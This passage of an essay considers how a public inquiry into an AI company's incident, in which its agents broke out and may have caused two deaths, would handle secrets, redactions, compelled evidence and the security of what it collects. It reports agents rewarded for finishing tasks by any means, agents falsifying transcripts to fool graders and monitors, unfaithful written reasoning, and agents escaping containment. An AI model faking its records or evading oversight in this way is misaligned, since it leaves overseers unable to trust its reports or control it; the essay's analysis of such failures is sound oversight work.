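The judge asks whether publishing the passage would probably cause the harm Carrow describes, and whether readers need it to understand the cause of the incident or to protect themselves. Suppose the draft explains that Carrow's training rewarded agents for finishing tasks without checking how they did so, and includes the reward formula. Carrow objects that competitors could copy it. The judge could let the inquiry describe the fault but omit the formula, much as the NTSB publishes only as much of a trade secret as its findings require.

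Under the current British Act, the chair would make this decision. An outside judge is fairer to Carrow, because a chair who has written a passage will tend to think the public needs it. Government secrets are harder to handle, because if the Ministry of Defence objects to a sentence about its own version of the model, a minister can still issue a restriction notice, which the judge can't overrule unless Parliament changes the Act.

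### The public report

The report comes out on 14 October with a list of what it omits. An entry might record that the chair decided to withhold four paragraphs about a software flaw, that no conclusion depends on them, and that the inquiry's records office will publish them once the maker has repaired the flaw, or on 14 April 2028 at the latest. This goes further than the July report, which stated whether its notes left out any important redactions but gave no dates for releasing the redacted text.

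The report also grades its confidence in each finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do this for an invented case in which an AI financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. They assign high confidence to a cause traced with the developer's internal evidence, medium to a reconstruction from the user's logs, and low to conclusions based only on outward behaviour. In Carrow's case, two independent sets of records could show with high confidence that the agents broke in. Findings about the role of training might have medium confidence. A finding that no agent had copied itself elsewhere would probably have low confidence, because it would hold only if investigators had missed nothing.

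The secret annex goes to the minister and to the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. Opposition members of the committee can object if the public report gives a misleading impression of the annex.

### Where the comparison fails

Carrow owns most of the secrets and may have caused two deaths, so silence could save it a great deal of money. Governments also hide embarrassing facts, as the Arar case showed, but the usual reasons for trusting them don't apply to Carrow. Canadian judges defer to the government on security partly because ministers answer to voters. Carrow answers to its investors, so the judge should not give it the same benefit of the doubt. A government department's files normally pass to its successor, but a company's records may vanish if it goes bankrupt or changes owners, so the custodians need their own copies of Carrow's logs and transcripts.

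An inquiry into one company can also mislead the public about the others. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. If the inquiry never asks Carrow's competitors about similar faults, Carrow, whose victim happened to trace the attack, will look uniquely careless.

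The records may be unreliable in a way that government files seldom are. When people destroy evidence, as special forces staff did when they deleted data that the Afghanistan Inquiry wanted, investigators can question them and their colleagues. OpenAI's agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Ezell and colleagues also point out that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action, so it is an uncertain guide to the agent's motives. The best protection is to compare transcripts with records kept by others, such as the ambulance service's logs or a cloud provider's bills, though a purely internal incident may leave no such records.

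Publishing technical detail could also help attackers. Intelligence agencies have the same worry about their methods, but a software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, so the inquiry can withhold the details for months instead of decades. Methods of deceiving a monitoring system are likely to stay useful to attackers for longer.

Other AI agents could also misuse what the inquiry publishes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the published paper about their exercises and used it to work out how the exercises generated their answers. The paper also led them to believe, wrongly, that a grader would read their transcripts, so they put a lot of effort into faking them. A detailed public account of how Carrow's agents avoided detection could serve as instructions for later agents. The inquiry can still report that agents falsified records, how often they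 did so, and which kinds of record they could not reach, while sharing the method only with developers who need to defend against it.

### Does compulsion make people less candid?

Investigation by invitation works only when a company wants to be investigated, and after two deaths Carrow's lawyers would probably advise against it. This is a reason for compulsory powers, although one objection to them is that companies and engineers tell more to investigators they have invited. The July investigation gives this objection some support, since OpenAI's researchers answered questions freely and the company eventually supplied far more data than it first offered.

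An inquiry can also have the power to compel people to give evidence and rarely need to use it, as in Hogue's interviews. A summons makes it easier for some employees to speak, because they can point to it if their employer accuses them of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Compelling companies to hand over evidence may discourage them from keeping records. If a transcript might end up before a judge, a developer has a reason to keep fewer transcripts, and an engineer has a reason to raise doubts by phone instead of in writing. A legal minimum for record-keeping would reduce this problem. The EU requires providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, warns that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly.

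Keeping everything for years would be expensive and would threaten users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest a short default retention period, with longer ones for agents that handle money, have access to people's accounts or work with dangerous information. Records of internal tests like Carrow's should also be kept for a long time, and they usually contain little user data. But no rule can make an engineer put a worry in writing, and nobody has measured how much compulsion would change what staff at AI companies record.

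### A collection worth stealing

The inquiry would hold secrets from Carrow, the ambulance service and the Ministry of Defence, which would make it a target for thieves. METR (2026) describes two attacks on its own systems. In one, in March 2026, someone broke into an application that a researcher had put online, stole a key to publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first because it was accustomed to heavy use.

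In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to advanced models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished results. Staff had meant the database to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive outputs. An outside researcher found the vulnerability and reported it. METR believes the attackers never got in, and it has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

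METR sorts company data into four levels of sensitivity and restricts the top two, but that didn't help when somebody put data in the wrong place. Twenty-six people who handle new evidence every day will make similar mistakes, so the inquiry should collect less. The weights and training data stay at Carrow, where the engineers work on them. The second room holds the transcripts, the interviews and the hashes. Only two people keep the details of the unrepaired flaw. A regulator that receives incident reports has the same problem on a larger scale, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn of leaks and of attacks on the reporting systems.

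Leaving the weights at Carrow means trusting the company under investigation to look after them. A sealed copy that opens only with two keys, one held by Carrow and one by the custodians, makes that less risky. Carrow's premises are also not especially secure, since its own agents had already broken out of them.

After publication, the custodians delete the ambulance service's patient data. They keep the transcripts for at least five years, disconnected from any network, so that a later investigator can check the report against them. Somebody could steal the transcripts while they exist, but the inquiry has to accept that risk if it wants anyone to be able to correct its mistakes.
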